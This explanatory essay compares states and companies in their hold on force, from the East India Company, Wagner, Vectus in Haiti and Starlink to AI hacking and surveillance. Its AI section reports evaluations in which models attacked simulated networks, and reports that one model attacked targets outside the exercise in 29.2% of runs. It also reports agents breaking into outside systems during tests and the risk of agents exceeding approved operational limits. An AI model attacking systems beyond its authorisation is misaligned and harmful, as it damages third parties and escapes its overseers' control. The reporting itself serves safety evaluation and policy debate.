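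| Its staff's obedience | British officers who were also the king's subjects | Order them to serve the Crown |

The Company came closest to independence in its finances. From 1780, according to the Lowy Institute, it relied on money from Indian financiers, who preferred it to the Indian rulers they might have backed instead. But it could run short even while taxing a large part of India. In 1803 it took in £13.5 million in India and spent £14.0 million, according to the encyclopedia article *East India Company*.

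The Company's weakest point was the obedience of its officers. In 1683 its garrison at Bombay rebelled against a new governor, locked up his deputy and ran the town "in the name of the King". The rebels surrendered when the king sent a warship. If the directors and the Crown had given a Company officer contradictory orders, he would have had to think about his family, his property and his future in Britain, and he would have expected most of his colleagues to side with the Crown.

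So a company is independent of a state only if it can do without that state's law, money, supplies and territory, and if its staff will obey it rather than the state. Force is not a separate condition because an army depends on all of these.

The test also explains why the Company could overpower the Mughal emperor while remaining subject to the British state. It needed very little from the emperor. It collected Bengal's taxes itself, hired soldiers directly, and had its headquarters thousands of miles away, beyond his reach. His grant of 1765 gave it a useful legal title, but he couldn't enforce the terms, and in 1803 the Company's army captured Delhi, his capital.

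A company's dependence on the state doesn't give the state full control over it. The British state also relied on the Company, since customs duties on its imports once provided a tenth of government revenue, and Parliament took 85 years to bring it fully under control. A state can use a company's dependence only if it can do without the company. Cutting off supplies also takes time to work, because an army with full stores can keep fighting for a while.

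### Wagner's mutiny

In 2011 the Small Arms Survey estimated that private security workers outnumbered police officers by nearly two to one across 70 countries. The United States has about 1.2 million security guards, or roughly three for every two police officers. Yet few people expect them to seize power. They work for thousands of competing firms, most carry no gun, and when they face serious resistance they call the police. They use force delegated by the state, and few could do so for long without its support.

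The Wagner Group was a mercenary force with tanks, artillery and recent experience of war. It fought for Russia in Syria, several African countries and Ukraine, and was run by Yevgeny Prigozhin, a Russian businessman who had grown rich on state catering contracts. By early 2023 he was publicly accusing Russia's defence ministry of withholding shells from his men. In June the ministry ordered all volunteer units to sign contracts with it by 1 July, which would have taken his army away from him.

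On 24 June his men occupied the headquarters in Rostov-on-Don from which the Russian army directed much of the war in Ukraine, and sent a column towards Moscow. They shot down several aircraft and killed about a dozen airmen. Prigozhin claimed to have 25,000 men, though British officials thought he had about 8,000. Russia had hundreds of thousands of soldiers, but most were in Ukraine, so few stood between the column and the capital. Prigozhin said his men got within 200 kilometres of Moscow. That evening he turned them back, after Belarus's president, Alexander Lukashenko, brokered a deal that let him leave Russia without facing charges.

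Three days later President Vladimir Putin said that the state had paid Wagner about 86 billion roubles, roughly a billion dollars, in the year to May 2023. Wagner had no legal standing because Russian law doesn't recognise private military companies. In July the defence ministry announced that Wagner had handed over more than 2,000 pieces of equipment, including tanks. On 23 August Prigozhin died when his plane crashed north of Moscow. American officials suspected that he had been assassinated, which the Kremlin denied. The defence ministry's new Africa Corps took over much of Wagner's work in Africa, and in June 2025 Wagner announced that it was leaving Mali.

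Wagner depended on the Russian state for money, ammunition, bases and a legal right to exist, and its revolt was partly an attempt to stop the state from using that dependence. Wagner had only one item on the list, its fighters' obedience, and had that for at least a day. The test predicts the result well, but it is little help in judging how close the mutiny came to succeeding. Cutting off Wagner's pay would have made no difference that Saturday. Many Russian soldiers let the column pass without joining it or shooting at it, perhaps because they were waiting to see what others would do. If Prigozhin had reached Moscow and enough officers had expected him to win, he might not have needed his own supply of shells.

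### Contractors and drones in Haiti

A weak state may depend on its contractors more than they depend on it. In Haiti, gangs control about 90% of the capital, Port-au-Prince, according to a United Nations estimate cited in Truthdig's *Gangs, Drones and US Warships Besiege Haiti*. The gangs charge tolls on the main roads, and the finance ministry thinks they take $60–75 million a year on goods arriving from the Dominican Republic alone.

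In March 2025 the government of Prime Minister Alix Didier Fils-Aimé began using a foreign company, Vectus Global, against Haiti's gangs. Erik Prince heads the company. He also founded Blackwater, the American security company whose guards killed 17 Iraqi civilians in Baghdad in 2007. Nearly 200 contractors now work alongside Haitian police in a unit called the Task Force, according to Il Post's *La campagna con i droni esplosivi contro le gang di Haiti* (2026). The unit answers to the prime minister's office. Its main weapon is a small explosive drone that a pilot wearing video goggles steers into the target.

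Human Rights Watch counted at least 1,243 people killed in 141 drone operations between March 2025 and January 2026, including 17 children and at least 43 adults who reportedly didn't belong to gangs. Later totals are less complete. In *Inside Erik Prince’s secretive operation taking on Haiti’s gangs*, Paton Walsh and Hu (2026) report more than 2,000 strikes by October 2026 and count 85 civilian deaths in United Nations reports. Rights workers told them that some deaths probably go unreported.

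The campaign has had some success. The United Nations said in September 2026 that security operations had helped stop the gangs from expanding in the capital and cleared some areas, including parts of downtown. By early December gangs had left several central neighbourhoods, and Salvadoran soldiers with their own explosive drones had joined the fight. But Prince had promised to make the road from Port-au-Prince to the northern city of Cap-Haïtien passable within a year, and after eighteen months gangs still had checkpoints on it.

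A cleric who has lived in Haiti for many years told Il Post that soldiers and police don't have enough people to stay in the areas they retake. The NDC-R militia in eastern Congo also needed many people to rule its villages. Drones can kill gang members from a distance, but controlling an area afterwards still requires people on the ground.

Vectus also has a ten-year deal to help control the border with the Dominican Republic, for which it will get 10% of any new customs revenue. If the government managed to collect all the money that gangs now take from that trade, the company's share would be $6–7.5 million a year. Prince therefore has a reason to want trade to grow, as Olson's stationary bandit would. The deal also resembles the one the Mughal emperor made in 1765, when he let an armed foreign company collect the taxes in provinces he couldn't control.

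The resemblance is limited, because 200 contractors can't conquer a country of more than 11 million people. But Vectus can leave, and it could survive without Haiti's money and permission. Haiti's interim government has no working parliament and has postponed elections indefinitely, so it would struggle to replace the Task Force or hold it accountable.

The United States has more leverage over Vectus. The American ambassador confirmed that the State Department had licensed the company to export defence services, according to a Human Rights Watch report summarised in The Rio Times' *Port-au-Prince Hears Blasts, Drones Reported* (2026). American officials have nonetheless said that their government neither takes part in the contract nor pays for it. In July 2026 one told Reuters that the government had no oversight of the company's operations, according to The Straits Times' *US officials see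 closer ties with Trump ally Prince's security firm in Haiti*. The same month, an American colonel told Congress that informal coordination with Vectus would soon become a formal partnership. James I's advisers would have recognised this arrangement, and if Thomson is right, it will last until other governments start to hold Washington responsible for what the drones do.

### Starlink in Ukraine

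A company can also gain power over a war without soldiers. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, runs Starlink, a network of thousands of satellites that provides internet access through small portable dishes. SpaceX switched on Starlink in Ukraine within days of Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022. Ukrainian units soon relied on it to talk to one another, fly drones and direct artillery.

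SpaceX could therefore decide where the Ukrainian army had a working network. Walter Isaacson's 2023 biography of Musk said Musk had cut coverage near Crimea as Ukrainian sea drones approached the Russian fleet. Isaacson later corrected this, saying the area had no coverage and Musk had refused a Ukrainian request to turn it on. Musk said he didn't want SpaceX to be complicit in a major escalation of the war. In July 2025 Reuters reported that he had ordered engineers to cut service in parts of southern Ukraine during a counter-offensive in autumn 2022, and that troops lost contact as a result. SpaceX called the report inaccurate.

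SpaceX has also used its control in Ukraine's favour. Russian forces had been using smuggled dishes, so in February 2026 the company worked with Ukraine's defence ministry to block any that the ministry hadn't approved.

Ukraine has little hold over SpaceX. The company doesn't need Ukrainian law, territory or staff, and much of the money for Ukraine's Starlink service comes from other countries. Poland pays for many of the dishes. When its foreign minister suggested in March 2025 that Poland might look for another supplier, Musk replied that there was no substitute for Starlink.

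The American government has far more power over the company. SpaceX needs federal licences to launch rockets and use radio frequencies, it launches many of its rockets from military bases, and NASA and the Pentagon are among its biggest customers. A 1934 law lets the president take control of radio stations in a war. In June 2023 the Pentagon began paying for Starlink in Ukraine under a contract, which gave its officials some say over a service that Musk had run largely as he saw fit.

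By the five-part test, SpaceX is independent of Ukraine but not of the United States. But the American government would harm its own programs if it used its power over the company. In June 2025, during a public quarrel, President Trump threatened to cancel Musk's government contracts. Musk answered that SpaceX would start retiring Dragon, then the only American spacecraft regularly carrying astronauts to the International Space Station, but withdrew the threat within hours. The Wall Street Journal later reported that officials had reviewed SpaceX's contracts and concluded that they couldn't cancel most of them, because NASA and the Pentagon needed the work.

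## Do AI companies now surpass governments in hacking?

SpaceX had power over a war because it owned a network that an army relied on. A few AI companies have gained a different kind of power by building software that can break into computers with little human help. In April 2026 the American company Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview, judged it too good at hacking to release to the public, and chose for itself who could use it.

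Anthropic and competitors such as OpenAI and Google make frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Engineers turn a model into an AI agent by connecting it to software tools and letting it carry out multi-step tasks with little human direction. A government may need years to find and train a hundred more hackers, while a company can run a hundred more copies of an agent as soon as it has the computers.

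Public evidence suggests that AI companies' agents can outdo the hackers most governments employ. It doesn't show whether they can outdo the largest intelligence agencies, which keep their abilities secret. Superior skill is also less useful for controlling hackers than it may seem, because the hard part is finding and reaching them.

### When hacking counts as force

Weber's definition of the state covers only physical force, which most hacking doesn't involve. Criminals usually hack to copy data, steal money or lock files until the victim pays (ransomware). These are new ways of committing theft and extortion.

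Hacking becomes force when it does what a weapon could do. Around 2009, a computer worm called Stuxnet wrecked roughly 1,000 centrifuges at Iran's Natanz nuclear plant. Most experts attribute it to the United States and Israel, which could have got a similar result with a bomb. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), written by international lawyers at the invitation of a NATO-accredited centre in Estonia, similarly treats a cyber operation as a use of force if its scale and effects match those of a non-cyber operation that would count as one.

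Attacks on essential services are harder to classify. In December 2015 hackers cut off power to about 225,000 Ukrainian customers for several hours. In September 2020 ransomware crippled a hospital in Düsseldorf, and a woman died after an ambulance had to take her to another city. German prosecutors looked into a homicide charge but concluded they couldn't show the delay had killed her. A sensible reading of "physical force" would include a winter power cut that killed people, but not a leaked database.

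Hacking matters to the monopoly even when it hurts nobody, because governments claim the right to decide who may do it. Under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law on hacking, a company generally may not enter a thief's computer, even to delete the files he stole. Hacking can also weaken the state's physical force, since police who can't open their records or use their radios will catch fewer people.

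### What the tests found

The best public measurements come from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. Its staff built a simulated company network and had AI agents try to take it over. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimated that it would take a human expert about 20 hours.

In August 2024 OpenAI's GPT-4o completed fewer than two of the steps on average. In February 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 averaged nearly ten with the same computing budget and about 16 with a larger one. Neither model completed all the steps in any attempt. In April Claude Mythos Preview took over the whole network in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. A few weeks later OpenAI's GPT-5.5 took over the network in 2 of 10 attempts. In May AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had succeeded in 6 of 10. That version also completed a simulated attack on a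 power plant's control system in 3 of 10 attempts, the first time any model had done so.

Ten attempts are too few to rank the models, because a difference between three successes and two could easily be chance. The change since 2024, however, is far too large to be chance.

A 30% success rate is more useful to an attacker who can fail without consequences. If each attempt has an independent 30% chance, an attacker who tries ten times has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once. Failure had no consequences in AISI's simulation, where nobody was defending the network and agents weren't penalized for setting off alarms. AISI said it therefore couldn't tell whether Mythos Preview would succeed against well-defended systems. A real security team might notice the first failed attempt and shut the attacker out before the second.

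OpenAI went further on 1 September 2026, when it rated its own model, GPT-6 Astra, "Critical" for cyber abilities. This is the highest level in its internal safety rules, and none of its models had reached it before. The 2025 version of those rules reserves the level for a model that can, without human help, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems, or carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a broad goal. The rating is weaker evidence than an independent test because OpenAI was judging its own product. The company had some reason to exaggerate because a powerful model attracts customers, although the label also obliged it to restrict sales.

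AISI later tested an early version of Astra with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off. In 29.2% of simulated runs, the model completed an unrequested attack on targets outside the exercise, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. These rates reflect whether a model stays within limits as much as how skilled it is.

### Who gets the restricted versions

In April, Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to eleven named partners, including Apple, Microsoft, Google and the bank JPMorgan Chase, and about 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. It wanted them to find and repair flaws in their own systems before other companies built similar models. OpenAI released a version of Astra that refuses advanced hacking requests, and gave only a small group of testers access to the model's full abilities. Anthropic said that it had discussed Mythos with American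 officials, but both companies decided for themselves who got access, whereas privateers had needed a commission from the king.

These choices affect governments as well as customers. Intelligence agencies often rely on flaws that the software's maker hasn't discovered, and a flaw becomes nearly useless once the maker repairs it and users update. Anthropic said that Mythos had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. An agency somewhere had presumably been using some of them, so a company that sets out only to protect its customers may unknowingly deprive a spy service of a way to hack its targets.

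### What the tests leave open

AI agents have broken into real organisations. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that Chinese state-sponsored hackers had used its Claude model against about 30 targets, with the AI doing 80 to 90% of the work. The hackers got into only a few of them. OpenAI's and Anthropic's own agents have since broken into outside systems during tests that went wrong.

Criminals are also using agents. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Launches Countershift to Combat AI-Driven Cyber-Attacks*, the FBI warned in November 2026 that attackers had been using an automated tool called ARTEX since at least August. Some went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours. The FBI didn't say how many other attacks had failed or how well the victims had defended themselves.

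Comparing companies with intelligence agencies is harder because outsiders usually learn what an agency could do only years later, and often by accident. In 2016 and 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools apparently from the National Security Agency (NSA), the main US electronic spying agency. One exploited a Windows flaw that, according to former officials, the NSA had kept secret for more than five years, so no public test could have revealed that ability. Within weeks of the tool's publication, other hackers used it in the WannaCry attack, which locked more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries.

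Agencies also have means of access that skill can't replace and a frontier model doesn't provide. They can recruit an employee of the target, tap a cable or demand records from a telephone company.

Government agencies can use the models too. The British government's AISI has tested frontier models with their safeguards off. An agency that combined such a model with its own informants and legal powers would be ahead of the company that built it, so a company's lead over its own government is likely to be short unless it can withhold its best model. Most other governments have less power over an American company and smaller hacking forces, so the company probably does have a lead over them. By the test that the East India Company failed, Anthropic depends on the United States for law, territory and staff, but on most other countries for very little.

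### Why better hackers don't deter worse ones

The state's enforcement advantage rests on detection, local superiority and enforcers who obey. Hackers can defeat all three without being better at hacking than the government.

Detection fails because attackers work through other people's computers and can plant misleading clues. Attribution, or identifying who carried out an attack, depends on matching technical traces with payments, intercepted messages and informants' reports. Hackers who disrupted the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea left traces that pointed to North Korea, but American prosecutors later charged Russian military intelligence officers. The FBI's first public cyber strategy, released in September 2026, commits the bureau to attributing attacks wherever possible, according to Mondaq's *Declassified*.

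Local superiority fails when the state knows who the attacker is but can't get to him. In 2017 American prosecutors charged two officers of the FSB, Russia's security service, and two criminal hackers over a breach of Yahoo. One of the hackers lived in Canada, where police arrested him, and an American judge sentenced him to five years in prison. The other three defendants lived where the United States could not have them arrested.

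A third weakness for governments is that much of their enforcement depends on private companies, which hold the records and own the networks. The companies' executives may obey a court order and still refuse to do more.

Suppose a government identifies 30% of the hackers who attack its citizens, can reach 10% of those it identifies, and wins 90% of the confrontations that follow. It then punishes 2.7% of the attackers. If its officers won every confrontation, it would punish 3%. If it instead kept its original skill but could reach twice as many hackers, it would punish 5.4%. At 2.7%, a punishment would have to be about 37 times as large as the profit from the crime to deter a hacker who weighs the expected gains and losses, and criminals respond poorly to severe but unlikely punishments.

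The real rate may be even lower. In 2018 the American think tank Third Way estimated that the authorities made an arrest in about 3 of every 1,000 reported cyber incidents. The estimate is rough because one hacker can cause many incidents.

Cheap agents could make this worse by letting many more people carry out serious attacks, which would swamp enforcement. They could also make attribution harder, since attackers who use the same model may leave similar traces. But an attacker who rents a model from an AI company has to send it instructions, which gives the company information that the police don't have. Anthropic identified the Chinese campaign from activity on its own service. An attacker who runs a freely downloadable model on his own computers doesn't give any company this information.

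### From takedowns to licensed hacking

When a state can't arrest hackers, it can still interfere with their equipment. Companies have helped with this for years, usually with a court's approval. In April 2011 the FBI got a court's permission to take over the servers controlling Coreflood, a network of infected computers, and to send those computers a command to stop running the malicious software. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law, an American policy group, traces operational cooperation between government and companies back to that case.

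Microsoft's Digital Crimes Unit goes to court to disable criminals' infrastructure. In May 2025 it used a court order to help take down about 2,300 web addresses belonging to Lumma, a service that stole passwords and had infected some 394,000 Windows computers in two months. Nobody had arrested the main developer, and security researchers saw Lumma's activity recover within weeks.

President Trump's memorandum of 12 August 2026, *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (White House, 2026), lets companies go much further. Vetted American companies may hack foreign criminal groups on the government's behalf in two ways. A "Cyber Surveillance Operation" secretly enters a system without its owner's permission, mainly to collect information. A "Cyber Effects Operation" disrupts, manipulates or destroys systems or the data on them.

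Two directors run the programme, one from the Justice Department and one from the Department of Homeland Security. They must coordinate and approve every operation in writing before a company acts. They may not approve one that is likely to kill or seriously injure someone, or that would amount to a use of force or an armed attack under international law. This "Critical Outcomes" rule limits the programme to hacking that falls short of violence, though an operation judged unlikely to hurt anyone could still do so by accident.

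The departments may also require each company to post a bond of at least $1 million, which it loses if it breaks its contract. A bond that size would hurt a small firm but hardly matter to Microsoft. A company that finds it has accidentally targeted an American or a computer in the United States must stop and report it. The departments review each company at least once a year.

The memorandum creates no new legal powers. It describes the companies' work as part of federal law enforcement's "lawful investigatory, protective, or intelligence operations". That wording closely follows the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act's exception for such activity by law enforcement agencies. So a company is protected only while it acts on the government's behalf, and without an approved plan the Act would apply to it as it does to any other hacker.

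The directors had 60 days, until 11 October, to write the operating procedures, and a classified annex governs part of them. Four days after the deadline, *US moves to staff leaders for industry-partnered offensive cyber program* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that the administration was still preparing the program and had not settled how to pay or protect companies.

### The case for the programme

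The main argument for letting private companies hack foreign criminal networks is that the government has too few hackers to pursue everyone responsible for cybercrime. Americans reported losing more than $20.8 billion to cyber-enabled crime in 2025, according to a White House figure given in Help Net Security's *White House authorizes private US companies to hack foreign criminal networks*. *The Presidential Memo on Combating Transnational Cybercrime*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, points out that some of the victims are large companies that own vast networks and want to retaliate. It also supports the provision for small specialist firms, which the government's usual way of buying hacking tools tends to exclude.

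Repeated takedowns could stop a ransomware gang that would survive a single one. Suppose a gang takes in 100 a month and spends 20, for a profit of 80. Each takedown costs it 25 in lost income over a week and another 10 for rebuilding. One takedown a month would cut its profit to 45, while three would leave it losing 25.

| Takedowns a month | Gang's monthly profit |
|---|---|
| 0 | 80 |
| 1 | 45 |
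| 2 | 10 |
| 3 | −25 |

Putting 50 such gangs out of business would take 150 takedowns a month. An agency that can manage only 20 would achieve little by spreading them evenly, but it could ruin six gangs and then move on to the next six, as Kleiman's theory of concentrated enforcement recommends. More contractors would speed this up. Detection is again the weak point, because a ruined gang can return under a new name, as ransomware gangs often do.

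In Defense One's *The Russian hurdle in Trump’s new offensive cyber program* (2026), Michael Daniel, a former White House cybersecurity coordinator, suggests that another benefit of hitting gangs that Russia protects is that it would force the Kremlin either to let them suffer or to admit its ties to them.

### Mistakes, retaliation and foreign law

The memorandum excludes only groups that are part of a foreign government or "wholly operated" under its direction, so a gang that works for Russian intelligence on some days and for itself on others is a permitted target. CSIS reads the exclusion more broadly than the text supports, as a ban on attacking any group associated with a state. Officials must also assume that a group is independent unless they have "clear intelligence" that it isn't.

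This matters most in Russia. The US Treasury says that Maksim Yakubets, the alleged leader of a gang called Evil Corp, worked for the FSB while his organisation robbed people for profit. Daniel himself thinks it is often impossible to determine a gang's exact relationship with the Russian government, and warns that the consequences would be greater if a company accidentally hit undercover intelligence officers. Companies may know less than the government about such ties, because agencies can share only part of what they know. Jason Kikta, a cybersecurity executive, called it "farcical" to suppose that companies are better than the NSA at identifying who is behind an attack.

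Kikta made the remark at a webinar summarised in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Inside the Presidential Memorandum on Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026). The remark is a good answer to anyone who expects companies to choose targets alone, but the directors can check a proposal against secret intelligence before approving it, which takes time. Nick Leiserson, another panellist, thought the programme could offer speed or protection against companies disrupting the government's own investigations, but didn't see how it could offer both. Thomson found a similar trade-off in privateering.

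Innocent people could also suffer, because criminals often work through hijacked servers. Destroying data on such a server could hurt a clinic or school that doesn't know a gang is using it. The memorandum has no public rule on who is responsible for the damage if a company follows an approved plan based on wrong intelligence.

A company that takes part may face revenge from the gang, a government that protects the gang, or both. Keeping the company's name secret might not help, since an adversary could publish it. CSIS adds that the administration's list of transnational criminal organisations includes Mexican drug cartels, and that companies fear for their employees' safety. Other governments may also license hackers. Fair Observer's *Why Cyber Privateering Threatens Geopolitical Stability* notes that China revised its National Defense Mobilization Law 16 days after Trump signed the memorandum.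 This was probably not a response, since China's legislature normally takes months to revise a law.

Foreign law is the hardest objection to answer. An employee who breaks into a server in Germany may be committing a crime there, even if Washington approved it, and German police could arrest her if she travels there. Leonard Bailey, who used to head the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, said at the same webinar that the government can't protect companies from foreign civil and criminal law. "They're buying a lot of risk without much protection," he said. Companies may also lose legal powers they already have to protect their own networks, because some of those powers don't apply to anyone acting for the government.

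For these reasons Bailey (2026), in *The Clear, the Muddy, and the Insoluble*, doubts that executives of companies able to act at scale will join the programme. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law similarly thinks that most boards don't see fighting Iran's Revolutionary Guards or the FSB as their business. If they are right, the programme will mostly attract small contractors who depend on government work. These contractors would add less capacity than the White House hopes, but their dependence would make them easier to control.

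### Delegation at home, intrusion abroad

Seen from inside the United States, the programme is an example of the state's monopoly, because companies may do only what officials have approved and their right to do it comes from the government. The programme is stricter than privateering, in which captains chose which ships to attack. A bill in Congress would bring back letters of marque for hackers, but lawmakers hadn't acted on it when Bloomberg Government published *New Trump Cyber Strategy Prompts Companies to Mull Legal Limits*.

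Commercial contracts could still weaken the government's control. The memorandum allows participating companies to sign agreements with other businesses, receive threat information from them, and propose operations in response. A bank that had been robbed could therefore pay a hacking company to propose an attack on the gang responsible. Officials would still decide whether to approve the attack, but paying customers would have influenced the proposals before them. The companies must disclose these contracts to the government, but not to the public.

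On Weber's definition, Washington has no power to license a break-in on a server in another country, such as Germany. Hacking a gang's server isn't usually physical force, but it still overrides the other state's right to decide who may enter computers in its territory. Governments already do this to one another through their spy services, usually without admitting it. The American programme does it under a published policy and through private companies, which makes it harder to deny.

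The programme could also give AI companies a role that no one has assigned to them. The memorandum tells officials to automate parts of the process, and *License to Hack*, a note by the law firm Crowell & Moring, warns that AI agents used in operations could exceed the approved limits faster than people could stop them. A director who signs a plan can't supervise thousands of actions an hour, so whether an agent keeps to the plan depends partly on how Anthropic or OpenAI trained it. Those companies could also refuse to let contractors use their models for this work, and contractors that depended on those models would have to use worse ones or none.

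## Who holds the advantage in surveillance, governments or companies?

Police can't punish a hacker they can't find, however skilled their own hackers are. The same is true of thieves, tax evaders and people organising a banned protest. AI reduces the labour needed for this detective work more than for any other part of enforcement, and private companies hold much of the data the work requires.

### Why detection gets cheaper first

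The Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about 91,000 employees and 189,000 informants in 1989, together about one for every 60 inhabitants. It had plenty of microphones and cameras, but somebody had to listen to each tape and write up each report, which limited how many people it could watch.

Suppose a government wants to read every message in a city of a million people, who each write 40 messages of 20 words a day. That is 800 million words a day. A person reading 250 words a minute for eight hours gets through 120,000 words, so the job would take nearly 6,700 readers. If a language model can read a million words for 10 cents, it could do the same work for $80 a day. Arresting somebody still takes officers and a car, and AI has done little to make either cheaper.

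Police used to have to suspect a person before they could follow her, but stored data now often lets them reconstruct where she went last month. Jacobs, in *The Supreme Court just ruled that police need a warrant*, quotes the computer scientist Jason Hong, who says that because tracking costs so much less, police "might be more prone to use it all the time."

The 100 people each gain 1 by breaking a rule and face a fine of 5 if caught. If the state can fine everyone it catches, they lose on average by breaking the rule once p, the chance of being caught, exceeds 20%.

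Suppose each of 100 people would gain 1 from an offense, the fine is 5, and the state catches only 10% of offenders. To deter them, the state could raise the fine to just over 10 or catch more than 20% of offenders. If one officer can watch five people a day, chosen at random, and notices anything they do, catching more than 20% means watching 21 people, which takes five officers. If software lets an officer watch 50 people, one officer gives every offender a 50% chance of being caught, and a fine of just over 2 is enough. The state gets the same obedience with a fifth of the staff and less than half the fine. The real saving may be larger, because offenders respond more to the certainty of punishment than to its severity.

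This assumes that the state punishes only the guilty. If it also fines each innocent person with probability q, obeying costs 5q on average, and people obey only if p − q is more than 20 percentage points. If the state catches 25% of offenders but also fines 10% of innocent people, the gap is 15 points, so all 100 people would break the rule.

Some real surveillance systems select their targets crudely. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) compares six surveillance and targeting systems in six countries. One is the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, which police in the Chinese region of Xinjiang use to monitor the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority. It combines advanced cameras with medical, electricity and phone records, but selects people for detention by simple rules, some based on things like facial expressions.

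Careless accusations can make people cautious rather than defiant, though. Officials in Xinjiang can also report people for giving money to a mosque, so a resident can lower her risk by staying away from mosques altogether. If the punishment is severe enough, a crude system can suppress many legal activities.

### Who has the data

Companies in rich countries record far more of people's daily movements than governments do. Google's Location History service logged a phone's position about 720 times a day, to within about 20 metres. Phone carriers' records average 101 location points a day and only place a phone within an area of one-eighth to four square miles.

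| Data or tool | Who usually holds it | How governments get it |
|---|---|---|
| Phone locations | Google, phone carriers, app makers, data brokers | Warrants and purchases |
| Messages | Email and messaging companies | Court orders |
| Sightings of number plates | Local police, businesses and residents' associations that rent cameras | Searches of a shared network |
| Faces | Passport and police databases, and companies that collect photos online | Their own records, and contracts |
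| Software that joins databases | Companies such as Palantir | Contracts |

The number-plate network belongs to Flock Safety, an American company with cameras in more than 6,000 cities, according to Sania and colleagues. Its customers own the data their cameras collect.

Governments have records that companies lack, such as tax returns and passport photos, and combining these with commercial data makes both more useful. In April 2025 the US immigration enforcement agency gave Palantir a contract worth about $30 million to build ImmigrationOS, a system for choosing and tracking people to deport.

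### Compelling, buying and copying

In May 2019 a man robbed a credit union in Virginia. Witnesses and security cameras suggested he had been on his phone, so police got a warrant requiring Google to list the phones within 150 metres of the building during the hour around the robbery. Google gave them anonymous data on 19 users, then named three after police narrowed the list. One was Okello Chatrie, whom prosecutors charged with the robbery.

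Police first asked Google for the location data of devices near a crime scene in 2016, and Google received more than 11,000 such requests in 2020. In *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), six of the nine Supreme Court justices held that obtaining this data is a search under the Fourth Amendment, which protects Americans against unreasonable searches, even though a company holds the data and even if the police want only an hour or two of it. The police can still make these requests with a proper warrant approved by a judge. The Court left it to a lower court to decide whether the warrant in Chatrie's case was valid.

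American agencies can also avoid warrants by buying data. In March 2026 the FBI's director, Kash Patel, told senators that the bureau buys location data and wouldn't promise to stop (Jacobs, 2026, *FBI admits buying Americans' location data and says it won't stop*). A 2018 Supreme Court ruling requires a warrant for location records that police demand from phone carriers, but doesn't explicitly cover data that brokers sell. Senator Tom Cotton defended the purchases on the grounds that anyone can buy the data. Senator Ron Wyden called them an end run around the Constitution, made more dangerous by AI that can search so much data.

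*Chatrie* strengthens Wyden's case, since the justices reasoned that people can expect their phone's location to be private. But the police in that case had demanded the data, so the Court didn't have to rule on purchases. The public also knows little about how much the police buy. American intelligence agencies published their first report on their commercial data purchases in September 2026, but Sherman (2026) points out in *Where Is Federal Law Enforcement's Data-Buying Transparency?* that federal law enforcement agencies have published nothing comparable.

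Section 702, the main American law for foreign surveillance of this kind, lets intelligence agencies collect the messages of non-Americans abroad, including those they receive from Americans, without individual warrants. According to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*, the law expired in June 2026, though existing court orders allow collection until 17 March 2027. The director of national intelligence told Congress that the lapse had not substantially reduced collection, but urged it to renew the law soon so that internet companies don't refuse to comply.

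European governments face stricter limits on face recognition. Since February 2025 the EU's AI Act has banned police from using live face recognition in public places except for a few purposes, such as finding a missing child, preventing a terrorist attack or locating a suspect in a serious crime. A judge or independent authority must normally approve each use. The Act also bans companies from building face databases by scraping photos from the internet. It doesn't cover national security.

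In mid-2025, 13 British police forces were using vans with live face-recognition cameras, though Britain had no specific law on police face recognition. The officers operating the cameras had wide discretion to judge when using them was proportionate.

China's rules on face recognition, in force since June 2025, limit companies more than police. A business must show that it needs the technology, offer customers another way to identify themselves, and register with the authorities once it stores the faces of 100,000 people. Since July 2025, people have also been able to prove their identity to websites through a government service, so websites receive less information about their users while the state may receive more.

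Russia takes data from services that people use for other reasons. The Moscow metro's Sfera system lets passengers pay with their faces, and it also connects to passport databases. Russia's 2022 law on biometric data exempts the police and intelligence services. In 2022 police used Sfera to detain 141 people for taking part in protests. Many past protesters also said that police had arrested them preemptively before big public holidays.

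### Protests and face recognition in China

The best evidence that detection reduces organised defiance comes from China in the 2010s. Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023), in *AI-tocracy*, linked news reports of 9,267 protests, public demands and political threats between 2014 and 2020 with about three million government contracts. They also identified 7,837 Chinese face-recognition software firms, which had signed some 28,000 contracts with police and other security agencies.

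When unrest in a prefecture (roughly the size of a large county) rose by one standard deviation, a measure of how much it normally varies, security agencies there bought 0.2 standard deviations more face recognition in the next quarter. They also bought more cameras. A year after buying the software, they hired fewer police, and more of the new recruits did desk work. This matches the saving predicted in the example of the five officers.

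Finding out whether the purchases worked is harder, because agencies buy most where they expect trouble. Beraja and colleagues got around this by using local weather, which does not depend on what the police have bought. On days when people are protesting elsewhere in China, the weather in a prefecture affects whether a protest happens there. The researchers checked whether weather that usually goes with unrest had a smaller effect where the police already had more face recognition.

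A one-standard-deviation increase in police face recognition reduced the effect of such weather by about a quarter, and by at least half where the police had also bought more cameras. Cameras on their own made no difference, which fits the Stasi's problem, since police can do little with recordings they can't search. Face recognition bought by other public bodies, such as schools and hospitals, didn't have a clear effect either, so the result probably isn't just a sign of better-run local government.

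The suppliers gained as well. Within two years of their first security contract in a prefecture with recent unrest, firms had each produced about ten more software products, a rise of 49%. Many of these products were for commercial customers, and the firms became three times as likely to start exporting. The researchers conclude that repression and innovation can reinforce each other.

These results have limits. Police forces that bought a lot of face recognition may have differed from others in ways the controls miss, and the estimated reduction in unrest is only just statistically significant in the simplest version of the test. A police force that is good at preventing protests might also be good at keeping them out of the news, although the researchers argue that censors mostly left local unrest alone. They also say that China's stability doesn't rest mainly on AI.

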